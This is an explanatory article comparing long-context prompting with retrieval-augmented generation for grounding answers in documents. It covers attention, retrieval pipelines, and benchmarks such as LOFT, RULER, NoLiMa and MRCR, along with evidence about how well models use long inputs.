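# Long-context models versus retrieval for grounding answers in documents

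## What are the two ways of giving a model documents to answer from?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, working out each new piece from all the text before it. Many people use language models to answer questions about documents such as contracts, manuals, patient records, and a company's internal files. There are two ways to give a model these documents. In long-context prompting, software puts the whole document or collection into the model's input for every question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program first searches the collection for relevant passages, and the model receives only those.

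### Why a model needs documents

Without documents, a model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge stops at a date, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives as April 30, 2026 for one of the strongest models of that year. It is also incomplete, since no public model has trained on a particular client's files. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model answering from memory sometimes invents the answer, and that even when it is right it cannot show the passage that supports it. Further training on the missing material often doesn't solve these problems, because it requires access to the parameters, which the makers of closed models do not give, and it can damage abilities the model already had.

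Supplying text with the question lets a model use new information without retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, tested this with two search indexes, one built from Wikipedia in December 2016 and the other from December 2018. The researchers asked the same system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed holders between those dates. With the older index it named the 2016 leader in 70% of cases, and with the newer one it named the 2018 leader in 68%. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 4% and 12%. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their best system got 44.5% right, while T5-11B, a far larger model answering without documents, got 34.5%. Models have improved greatly since 2020, but the reason for giving them documents is the same.

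### Tokens, the context window and attention

Models read text in tokens, and providers bill by the token. According to AI Central's *The Context Window*, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word email is about 1,300 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one call. The instructions, the documents, the conversation so far, the question and the answer must all fit inside it.

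A model relates the tokens in its context window to one another through an operation called attention. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* explains that before the model generates a token, it compares the latest token with every earlier one to find those that matter. Each token has a query vector, a list of numbers representing the kind of information relevant to it, and a key vector representing the information it can provide. Multiplying the latest token's query vector by an earlier token's key vector gives the strength of the match. The model repeats this for each token of its answer, so every word depends on the whole input, including pages irrelevant to the question.

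The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the input's length, because an input of *n* tokens contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Understanding AI estimates 9,216 comparisons per pair, because the model has 96 layers with 96 attention units in each. A 1,000-token input therefore takes about 4.6 billion comparisons, and a 10,000-token input takes about 460 billion. Engineers have since found ways to run the comparisons much faster, and some newer designs use attention in only a few of their layers.

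### The retrieval pipeline

RAG keeps the input short. Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence, in which software converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into chunks, short pieces that the system can search individually. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length is quick and predictable, but it can split an explanation in the middle, so some systems let neighbouring chunks overlap and others use a language model to choose where to cut.

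Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure that finds the embeddings nearest to a given one without checking them all.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, with the same model or with a partner trained alongside it. It then scores the chunks by similarity. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. If *x* is the question, *z* a chunk, and **q** and **d** their embeddings, the probability that the search assigns to the chunk is

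*p*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*) ).

The system keeps the *k* best-ranked chunks, known as the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten.

This first ranking is rough because the chunks are embedded before the question is asked. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that processes the question and the candidate chunks together and ranks the chunks more accurately. The reranker is slower, so it runs only on a shortlist. Tang and colleagues write that the first search should miss as few relevant chunks as possible, and the reranker should move irrelevant ones down the list.

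Last comes generation. Today's default is to paste the surviving chunks and the question into one prompt, which works with any model that can take the extra length. The 2020 system did something more elaborate. It ran the generator separately for each chunk and averaged the results, giving more weight to chunks that the search had scored highly:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top-k chunks,

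where *y* is the answer. (A second version took this average afresh at every token.) The generator never had two chunks in front of it at once. A current model does, and can combine a fact from one with a fact from another.

Keyword search is the older alternative to embeddings. It usually uses a scoring formula called BM25, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. It fails when the question and passage express the same meaning in different words, but Tang and colleagues consider it often the safer choice for rare strings such as proper names, identifiers and pieces of code. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained search with BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, perhaps because those claims center on named people and things. Because the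 two kinds of search fail in different cases, many systems use hybrid search, which runs both and merges the rankings.

### Long-context prompting

In the other approach, the software puts the full text in the model's context window and adds the question, with no chunks, index or ranking. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends starting with this by default for Google's Gemini models. Some developers go further and argue that the search step is now unnecessary.

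With long-context prompting, selection still happens, but inside the model, through attention. Like embedding search, attention multiplies a query vector by the vectors of the candidates. But a search program compares the question with whole chunks, usually once, and discards those that score below a cutoff. Attention compares individual tokens in every layer and discards nothing, so a sentence that had little effect on the first word of the answer can have a large effect on the tenth. Search also produces a list of chunks that a person can read when an answer looks wrong, which long-context prompting does not.

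For years, few documents fit in a model's context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens in 2020. The model behind the first ChatGPT, in late 2022, had a window of 4,096 tokens according to AI Central, or 8,192 according to Understanding AI. GPT-4's window grew from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens during 2023. Gemini's had grown from 32,000 to a million by May 2024, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*, and OpenAI reached a million in April 2025 with GPT-4.1, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Cheaper GPT-4.1 Models to Attract Enterprise Clients* reported. Growth has largely paused at about that size. Google offered two million tokens in 2024, but its strongest model of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, takes one million, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. Anthropic's *Claude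 Fable 5.1* also lists one million. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### One question, both routes

A user has a 200-page manual for an air compressor. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the manual is roughly 80,000 tokens, or 60,000 words. The user asks, "How often do I change the intake filter if the machine runs in a quarry?" Page 41 has a maintenance table with an interval of 500 hours for the intake filter. Page 163 has a note, under a heading about operating conditions, that all service intervals halve where the air is dusty. The right answer is 250 hours, and because finding it requires combining facts from both pages, this is a multi-hop question.

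With RAG, the software has already cut the manual into some 600 chunks of 100 words. The table on page 41 matches the question in wording and subject, so it ranks near the top. So does a passage on changing the oil filter, but it is a distractor, text that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question. The note on page 163 is harder to find. It mentions neither filters nor quarries, so keyword search has almost nothing to match. Embedding search has a better chance, because dust and quarries are related in meaning. Suppose the system passes on the top ten chunks, about 1,300 tokens. If the note is among them, the model gets both facts and can work out 250 hours. Otherwise, it will probably answer 500.

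With long-context prompting, the model receives all 80,000 tokens of the manual, so there is no search step that could miss page 163. The model has to connect one sentence on that page with one row of a table 122 pages earlier, with everything else in the manual, including the text about the oil filter, in the same window. The input is about sixty times as long as the ten chunks, so the model has some 3,600 times as many pairs of tokens to compare, though the difference in price is much smaller. The whole manual goes in again for the next question about the compressor, whereas the RAG system reuses its existing index.

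### Correct answers and grounded answers

Grounding means making an answer rest on the supplied documents, so that a reader can check it against them. A grounded answer can still be wrong. The answer "500 hours" rests on a table the user can look up on page 41, but it is wrong for a quarry. A model might also give the correct answer, "250 hours", without grounding it in this manual, because its training data included other compressor manuals with the same rule. That answer would be correct only because this manufacturer follows the common rule.

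On Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved documents contained it. They count this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy out passages would score zero in those cases. It is an advantage in a trivia quiz, but a hazard for somebody checking a clause in a contract, because the answer looks just like one that came from the contract.

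A model can even draw on both memory and documents within a single phrase. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Hemingway and tracked which retrieved document each token drew on. One document dominated at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its dominance faded after the first token. The researchers concluded that the generator could finish the title from memory. To check, they gave the same generator the opening words without any documents, and it completed the title.

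An answer can also be faithful to its documents but out of date. In the world-leaders test, the system using the 2016 index named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time, regardless of which year the user meant. Grounding an answer in a source carries over the source's errors as well as its facts, but it lets the reader find the source and check its date.

Neither method guarantees a grounded answer. Gao and colleagues note that a model with passages in its prompt may draw on its parametric knowledge or keep to what the passages contain, depending on the task. A developer who wants the model to keep to the passages has to tell it to, and also has to decide what it should do when the manual gives no filter interval. The grounded response then is abstention, which means declining to answer because the documents do not contain the answer.

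The distinction also matters for interpreting test results. Tang and colleagues observe that scoring only the final answer doesn't reveal whether the search missed the evidence or the model received it and ignored it. The lucky "250 hours" would also count as a success. Catching it requires checking the answer against the passages, for instance by having the model cite them and measuring whether each citation supports its statement.

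## Why might a million-token window make retrieval unnecessary?

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on February 15, 2024, which made it a practical question whether long context windows could replace the search step. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that it could process up to a million tokens at once. They cited the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model is asked for one fact hidden in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the fact 99% of the time in texts as long as a million tokens.

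Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?* (2024) reports that the team originally aimed for 128,000 tokens, and that one of its researchers, Machel Reid, at first wondered what anybody would use a million for. LlamaIndex's *Towards Long Context RAG*, a response to the announcement, reports that some developers already considered RAG dead.

### The case for dropping retrieval

A search step can lose the answer before the model reads anything, as with the note on page 163 of the compressor manual. *LongR*, a 2026 paper about training a model to consult its evidence while it reasons, makes this argument on the grounds that passages resembling the question may lack the surrounding text that connects one piece of evidence to another. Searching several times helps only partly, because each search still depends on a well-chosen query.

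Long-context prompting also removes the need to cut documents up. LlamaIndex, which makes retrieval software, conceded that this would be "a huge blessing" to developers.

Some questions need the whole text. To find which of forty contracts has the shortest notice period, a model needs the notice period from every contract, and a search that returns ten chunks can't cover them all. Google's favorite example is translation into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google Cloud says that Gemini, given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences, learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same materials. The rules for translating any one sentence are scattered through such a grammar, and a search for the English sentence would probably miss most of them.

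The remaining argument is that retrieval requires somebody to maintain the chunking, the embedding model, the index and often a reranker. SitePoint describes a developer who had built a full pipeline before someone noticed that the whole collection was about 150,000 tokens and fit in a single Gemini prompt. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?*, a developer's blog post from April 2026, questions the need for a vector database, which stores embeddings, when the material fits in the window.

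A simpler system can still include search, however. Arye (2026), in *RAG Complexity Is a Bet Against the Model*, argues that each added component is a bet that models will stay too weak to manage without it. Arye's system is a single database table with a keyword index and an embedding index, which the model searches as needed. It answered 56% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, compared with 43% for a more elaborate published pipeline, though some of the gain may come from a newer model.

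### Google DeepMind's 2024 test

In June 2024, Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model with a long window could do the work of a search system. Their paper, *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, introduced LOFT, a benchmark built from 35 datasets. For the question-answering part, they took up to 100 test questions per dataset, collected the passages that answer them, and added random passages until the collection reached the target size, up to a million tokens.

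Gemini 1.5 Pro then answered with the entire collection in its window. The comparison was a RAG system in which an embedding model called Gecko picked 40 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered from those. The scores below are for collections of 128,000 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Dataset | Type of question | Whole collection | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
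| Natural Questions | Single fact | 84% | 71% |
| TopiOCQA | Follow-up in a conversation | 34% | 35% |
| HotPotQA | Multi-hop | 75% | 70% |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 55% | 45% |
| QAMPARI | Several answers | 44% | 55% |
| QUEST | Several answers | 28% | 35% |
| Average | | 53% | 52% |

The multi-hop results support dropping retrieval, but the results on questions with several answers weaken part of the case, since having the whole text is supposed to help a model gather facts from many places. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Gecko being good at collecting every relevant passage. The other two models they tested with whole collections, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged 48% and 47%, both below the RAG system. On questions about databases, Gemini scored 38% when it read the database as text, while a system that translated the question into a database query scored 65%.

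Memory does not explain Gemini's scores, since without any documents it got only 37% on Natural Questions and 10% on MuSiQue. Moving the question from the end of the prompt to the beginning lowered the average across eleven datasets from 64% to 51%. Putting the documents before the question can also make long-context prompting cheaper, because prefix caching stores the model's processing of a repeated input for reuse in later calls.

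These collections were small, though. The Natural Questions collection had 883 passages, compared with 21 million chunks in the index that Lewis and colleagues built in 2020. QUEST had 328, so the RAG system could pass about an eighth of the collection to the model. When the researchers enlarged the collections to a million tokens, Gemini's accuracy dropped. They also acknowledged that real applications may involve millions or even billions of documents. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports using LOFT to guide development and greatly improving on Gemini 1.5's results.

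### The reply

Defenders of retrieval usually argue first that many document collections are too large to fit in the window. LlamaIndex calculated in 2024 that a million tokens hold about seven of Uber's annual filings with the US securities regulator, while many companies' collections run to gigabytes or terabytes. A firm that builds retrieval systems wrote on HackerNoon that one client's content totaled 6.1 billion tokens.

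A subtler objection is that prefix caching works less well when documents change. Without caching, the new version of a document can go in with the next question. With caching, replacing one document invalidates the cache for everything after it because, as LlamaIndex explains, the stored processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. A search index only needs new embeddings for the document that changed. HackerNoon's *Why RAG Might Actually Matter More Than Ever In 2025* makes the same point about data that changes often. Putting the documents that change most often last would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't help a collection in which everything changes.

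The same article discusses access permissions, using the example of an email assistant that must keep each user's messages from the others. Before ranking anything, a search program can exclude documents the user isn't allowed to see. A long-context system can also enforce permissions, but it must assemble a different input for each set of permissions, and users with different inputs share less of the cache.

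Husain and Clavié (2025) argue in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead* that million-token windows do not change the economics of putting everything into every query. When Google opened a two-million-token window to all developers, its product managers Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman (2024) noted in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* that input costs could grow with the window, and gave this as the reason for offering caching.

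Traceability matters most where an expert has to approve the answer. Alex Bowcut, head of engineering at Sphere, said on the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) that every conclusion in the automated tax compliance his company sells needs the correct legal citation. Gemini 1.5 Pro invented page numbers when LlamaIndex asked it for a summary with page references.

Many of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Google bills by the token, and a full million-token window holds about 770 times as many tokens as the ten chunks in the compressor example. On the retrieval side, LlamaIndex sells document processing, and Arye's employer, Tiger Data, sells databases. The HackerNoon article on permissions recommends storing data in a vector database such as Pinecone. Zilliz, another vector database company, responded to Gemini 1.5 with *Will Retrieval Augmented Generation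 (RAG) Be Killed by Long-Context LLMs?* Elastic, which sells a search engine, defends retrieval in *Longer context ≠ better*.

A company's claims are more informative when they go against its own interest. Elastic, which sells search software, accepts that a million tokens is in many cases more than all the data people have stored. Google Cloud, which sells access to long-context models, advises developers to leave out tokens the model doesn't need and warns that accuracy falls when a question requires several pieces of information.

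Part of the disagreement is about what counts as RAG. In hamel.dev's *I don't use RAG, I just retrieve documents*, Clavié counts any addition of outside documents to the prompt, even pasting them in by hand. By that definition, long-context prompting is a form of RAG and cannot replace it. The dispute only makes sense if RAG means having a program search for passages first.

A third position rejects both the long window and the fixed search step. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, proposes selective reading, which stores a long input as a file and gives the model a tool to read parts of it.

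### Four conditions

Long-context prompting can replace retrieval only if the collection fits in the window, the model uses what is in the window, the cost is acceptable, and a reader can check the answer. If the collection does not fit, the system still needs a search step to choose what goes in. If the model fails to use passages in its window, as the drop in performance at a million tokens in LOFT suggests it might, the answer will still lack that evidence.

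How often documents change mostly affects cost, through caching, and permissions determine which documents belong in a given user's collection. Anthropic ended its surcharge for long inputs in March 2026, as its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced, but a long input still costs more than a short one. Having the source in the window also does not guarantee a correct reference to it, since a model can still invent page numbers.

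### How much fits in a million tokens

Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words. A reasonable range for the number of pages is 1,500 to 2,500, depending on how much text is on each. Anthropic's figure of 500 pages for 200,000 tokens works out at 2,500 pages per million, with about 300 words per page. Elastic puts a million tokens at about 2,000 small A5 pages. AI Central's *The million token models* equates ten million tokens with 15,000 pages, or 1,500 per million, with about 500 words per page.

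Lee and colleagues filled only 90% of each window with documents, to leave room for instructions and for differences in how models count tokens.

The table compares some real collections, and the compressor manual, with a window of exactly one million tokens. Belcak and colleagues estimated the lengths of the books. *MultiHop-RAG* (2024), a benchmark for multi-hop questions, has 609 news articles averaging 2,046.5 tokens, or about 1.25 million tokens in total. The Wikipedia figure is converted from the 2.1 billion words that *Hierarchical Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model with Rethink for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2024) reports for a standard research collection.

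| Collection | Tokens | Million-token windows filled |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor manual, 200 pages | 80,000 | 0.08 |
| SitePoint's example | 150,000 | 0.15 |
| One Uber annual filing | 160,000 | 0.16 |
| *War and Peace* | 753,000 | 0.75 |
| King James Bible, both testaments | 1,043,000 | 1.04 |
| MultiHop-RAG news articles | 1,246,000 | 1.25 |
| Wikipedia research collection | 2.8 billion | 2,800 |
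| The client described on HackerNoon | 6.1 billion | 6,100 |

A million-token window easily holds a manual, a long contract or a few annual reports, but not a modest set of news articles, and a large company's archive exceeds it thousands of times over. At LlamaIndex's conversion rate of about 40 megabytes per ten million tokens, one gigabyte of plain text would fill about 250 windows. Company files usually also contain images and formatting, so applying this rate to their size on disk can overstate how much text there is to read.

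Larger windows could hold larger document collections, but they have been slow to arrive. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, the research group Epoch AI wrote that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would reach 6.1 billion tokens in under three years. Instead, growth has largely paused. Google had a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but, according to Epoch AI, withheld it because of the cost. That window would have held less than 0.2% of the 6.1 billion tokens. Organizations can keep documents private by running open-weight models on their own machines, but several of these models have smaller windows. Belcak and colleagues list four with windows of 200,000 to 262,000 tokens.

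A context window can sometimes hold everything needed to answer a question even when it cannot hold the whole archive. A lawyer asking about one client's lease, for example, needs only that client's file, which may fit. If that file is already identified, the software can load all of it without ranking any passages. But if the lawyer asks which of the firm's past clients had a similar clause, the answer could be anywhere in the archive, so the software has to search it.

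## Does a model use everything in its window?

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99% on the needle-in-a-haystack test, but that test is easier than most real questions, so the score is weak evidence that a model uses everything in its window. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a harder test written by readers of books, points out that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) adds that the question usually repeats the needle's wording, so a model can succeed by matching words.

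*RULER* (2024) tested 17 models with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models had perfect scores on the needle test, but almost all got worse at RULER's other tasks, such as combining facts or answering questions, as the input grew. With long inputs, they failed to ignore distractors, copied from the input or relied on what they had learned in training. At 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba-1.5-large stayed above 90%, while GPT-4 scored 81.2%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

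### Position in the input

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues tested whether the position of evidence in the context affects a model's accuracy. They took questions from Natural Questions, placed the document containing the answer among distractor documents, and varied its position. They also asked models to find the value for one key in a long list of key-value pairs. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. None of the models did equally well in every position.

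*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that one reason models lose information from the middle of long texts is that training on such texts does too little to teach them that the important passage could be anywhere. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model lost much less information from the middle, so at least part of the weakness comes from training and not from attention itself.

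Newer models show the effect less consistently. Chroma, which sells a search database, tested 18 models in mid-2025 with needles in 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. In another Chroma experiment, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

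### Distractors

Distractors attract the model's attention because they resemble the evidence. In The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind warns that giving more attention to one token inevitably leaves less for the others. In a longer input, more text competes with the evidence for attention.

Chroma tested this with the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle contained the answer, to write every week. Chroma then wrote four distractors: advice from a professor, the college classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the writer no longer considered the best. The needle closely matched the question, so models found it easily when it was alone.

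Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. Distractors did more harm in longer inputs, and some misled models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when they were uncertain, while OpenAI's models often gave a confident wrong answer.

The order of the surrounding sentences can affect results even when the text contains no distractors. Chroma found that all 18 models did better when the needle was placed among shuffled sentences than in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument and might be expected to stand out. Chroma has no explanation for this. Since real documents are coherent, a test that pads its inputs with random sentences may make models look better than they are.

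### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Attention can easily match a question to evidence that uses the same words. When they share no words, as with the quarry question and the manual's note about dusty air, the model has to infer the connection.

In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues released NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", to test this. It resembles the needle test, but the question and needle share almost no words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Chroma calculates that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require such outside knowledge, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as trouble with the long input. Comparing the same model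 at different input lengths largely avoids this problem, because its knowledge stays the same.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares the effect of input length on two benchmarks, using two small open-weight models. When the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, the same increase lowered each model's score by only about ten points, from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4%. The researchers also adjusted how the models encode each token's position according to the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, so accuracy still fell by almost half as the input grew. Leading models are much stronger and would score higher.

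Chroma separated the effect of wording from that of outside knowledge. For each of two questions, it wrote eight needles that answered the question but varied in how similar their wording was to it. It measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the question and the needle, averaging over five embedding models. It also checked that the surrounding text contained no other answer. With short inputs, the stronger models did well even on the least similar pairs, so they could connect the question to the needle. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell faster for those pairs than for the similar ones.

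### Length without distraction

All of these experiments made the evidence harder to find or easier to confuse with other text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed these difficulties step by step to see whether length still reduced performance.

They began with short problems that models usually solve: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming exercises (HumanEval), and an invented task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the beginning of the input, where models find it most easily, the question at the end, and essays in between.

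In a separate run, the researchers tested whether the models could find the evidence by asking them to recite it along with the question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

The essays might still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B, another small model from 2024, lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the addition task. In one example, the input contained x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and the question. The model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, then concluded that x3 could not be found because x2 was unknown.

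Distance between the evidence and the question does not seem to fully explain the losses. The researchers moved the spaces to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question, and still measured losses of up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Lastly, they put the filler back in the middle and masked it, which means they blocked the models from attending to it at all. The models now attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short version. The only difference was that the evidence and question were up to 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy still fell on every task:

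| Task | Llama, short | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, short | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

A model encodes each token's position as well as its content, so tokens it cannot see can still affect it through the positions they take up. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier findings that models get more practice with some positions than others during training. A model that has rarely had to relate tokens 30,000 positions apart may do it badly.

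However, no run removed both the filler and the distance between the evidence and the question. The masked runs kept the distance, and the runs with the evidence next to the question kept the visible spaces. The results rule out a failure to find the evidence, but they don't show whether the remaining harm comes from the distance, the spaces, or both.

Larger models also did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition right. The largest drop for either was seven points, for GPT-4o on school mathematics, where Gemini's score rose by 6.2 points. The paper gives Claude identical figures for addition and programming, which looks like a copying error. The paper's title is fair for two small models from 2024, but much less so for the larger ones.

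As a remedy, Du and colleagues also tried having the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only the recitation and the problem. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most four points on RULER's question-answering tasks. The remedy in effect adds a retrieval step in which the model does the searching, and it works only if the model recites the right evidence.

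### Recall in the leading models

Recall from long inputs has improved greatly since these studies. The usual measure is MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution), a test that OpenAI published. Each long conversation in the test contains several nearly identical requests with their responses, and the model must reproduce a specified response. For example, if the user has asked for a poem about the same animal eight times, the model might have to repeat the sixth poem. The other seven poems are distractors, so this eight-needle version is much harder than finding a single needle.

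In early 2026, AI Central reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens and Gemini only 26.3%, although both had million-token windows. The gap was real, but the two figures came from different testers. Anthropic reported 76% when it released Opus 4.6 in February, and Aigazine lists both 76.0% and 78.3%, from two setups of the test. The 26.3% is Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) traces it to the model's evaluation card. Context Arena, an independent tester, got a similar 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*.

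The test setup can change a score by several points. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 70.0% in OpenAI's test and 63.9% in Context Arena's. This 6-point difference is far too small to explain a 50-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI has since gone well beyond both. The table lists models from oldest to newest. Figures for the two newest OpenAI models in it come from OpenAI, and *Long Context Benchmarks* collected the rest. The lengths and setups differ, so small differences between companies mean little.

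| Model | Shorter input | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% (up to 128,000 tokens) | 16.4% (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% (128,000) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% (256,000) | 76.0% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% (256,000–512,000) | 36.6% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |

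OpenAI's score on the longest inputs rose from 36.6% with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 96.3% with GPT-6 Astra, released that September. But newer models don't always score higher. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at only 32.2%, less than half the score of the older Opus 4.6. OpenAI's comparison has no MRCR scores for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can reliably recall text from almost anywhere in a million tokens, but a developer choosing another model still has to check that model's score.

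### From recall to answering questions

MRCR measures whether a model can find a passage and copy it out. A lawyer may need this to get the wording of a clause from the sixth draft of a contract and not the fifth. But the prompt specifies what kind of passage to find, and the model doesn't have to draw any conclusion from it. MRCR also doesn't test whether a model can identify missing text, as it must when a user asks which contracts have no termination clause. Chroma notes that models get worse at identifying missing text as inputs grow.

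Low recall scores can also make a model look worse at document work than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% at a million tokens on MRCR, which asks a model to tell apart eight nearly identical passages by their order. Most documents don't contain such passages. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that on LongBench Pro, a test of understanding long documents, the same model scored 74.50 with inputs of 8,000 tokens and 71.77 with 256,000.

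AA-LCR, a benchmark from the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2025), is closer to office work. Artificial Analysis describes it as 100 questions about sets of real documents, averaging about 100,000 tokens per set. A model cannot copy any of the answers from the text and must reason from several sources. In the current version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The documents range from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so even the longest fill only a tenth of a million-token window. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can handle a manual or a long contract, but not that it can handle a full window.

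Better recall does not always bring better reasoning. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 picked up buried details that Opus 4.5 missed, but *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on AA-LCR, a long-context reasoning benchmark.

The contrast is larger on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test built by Wisedocs in which models must piece together information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance claims reviewers do. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7%, despite its near-perfect recall on MRCR.

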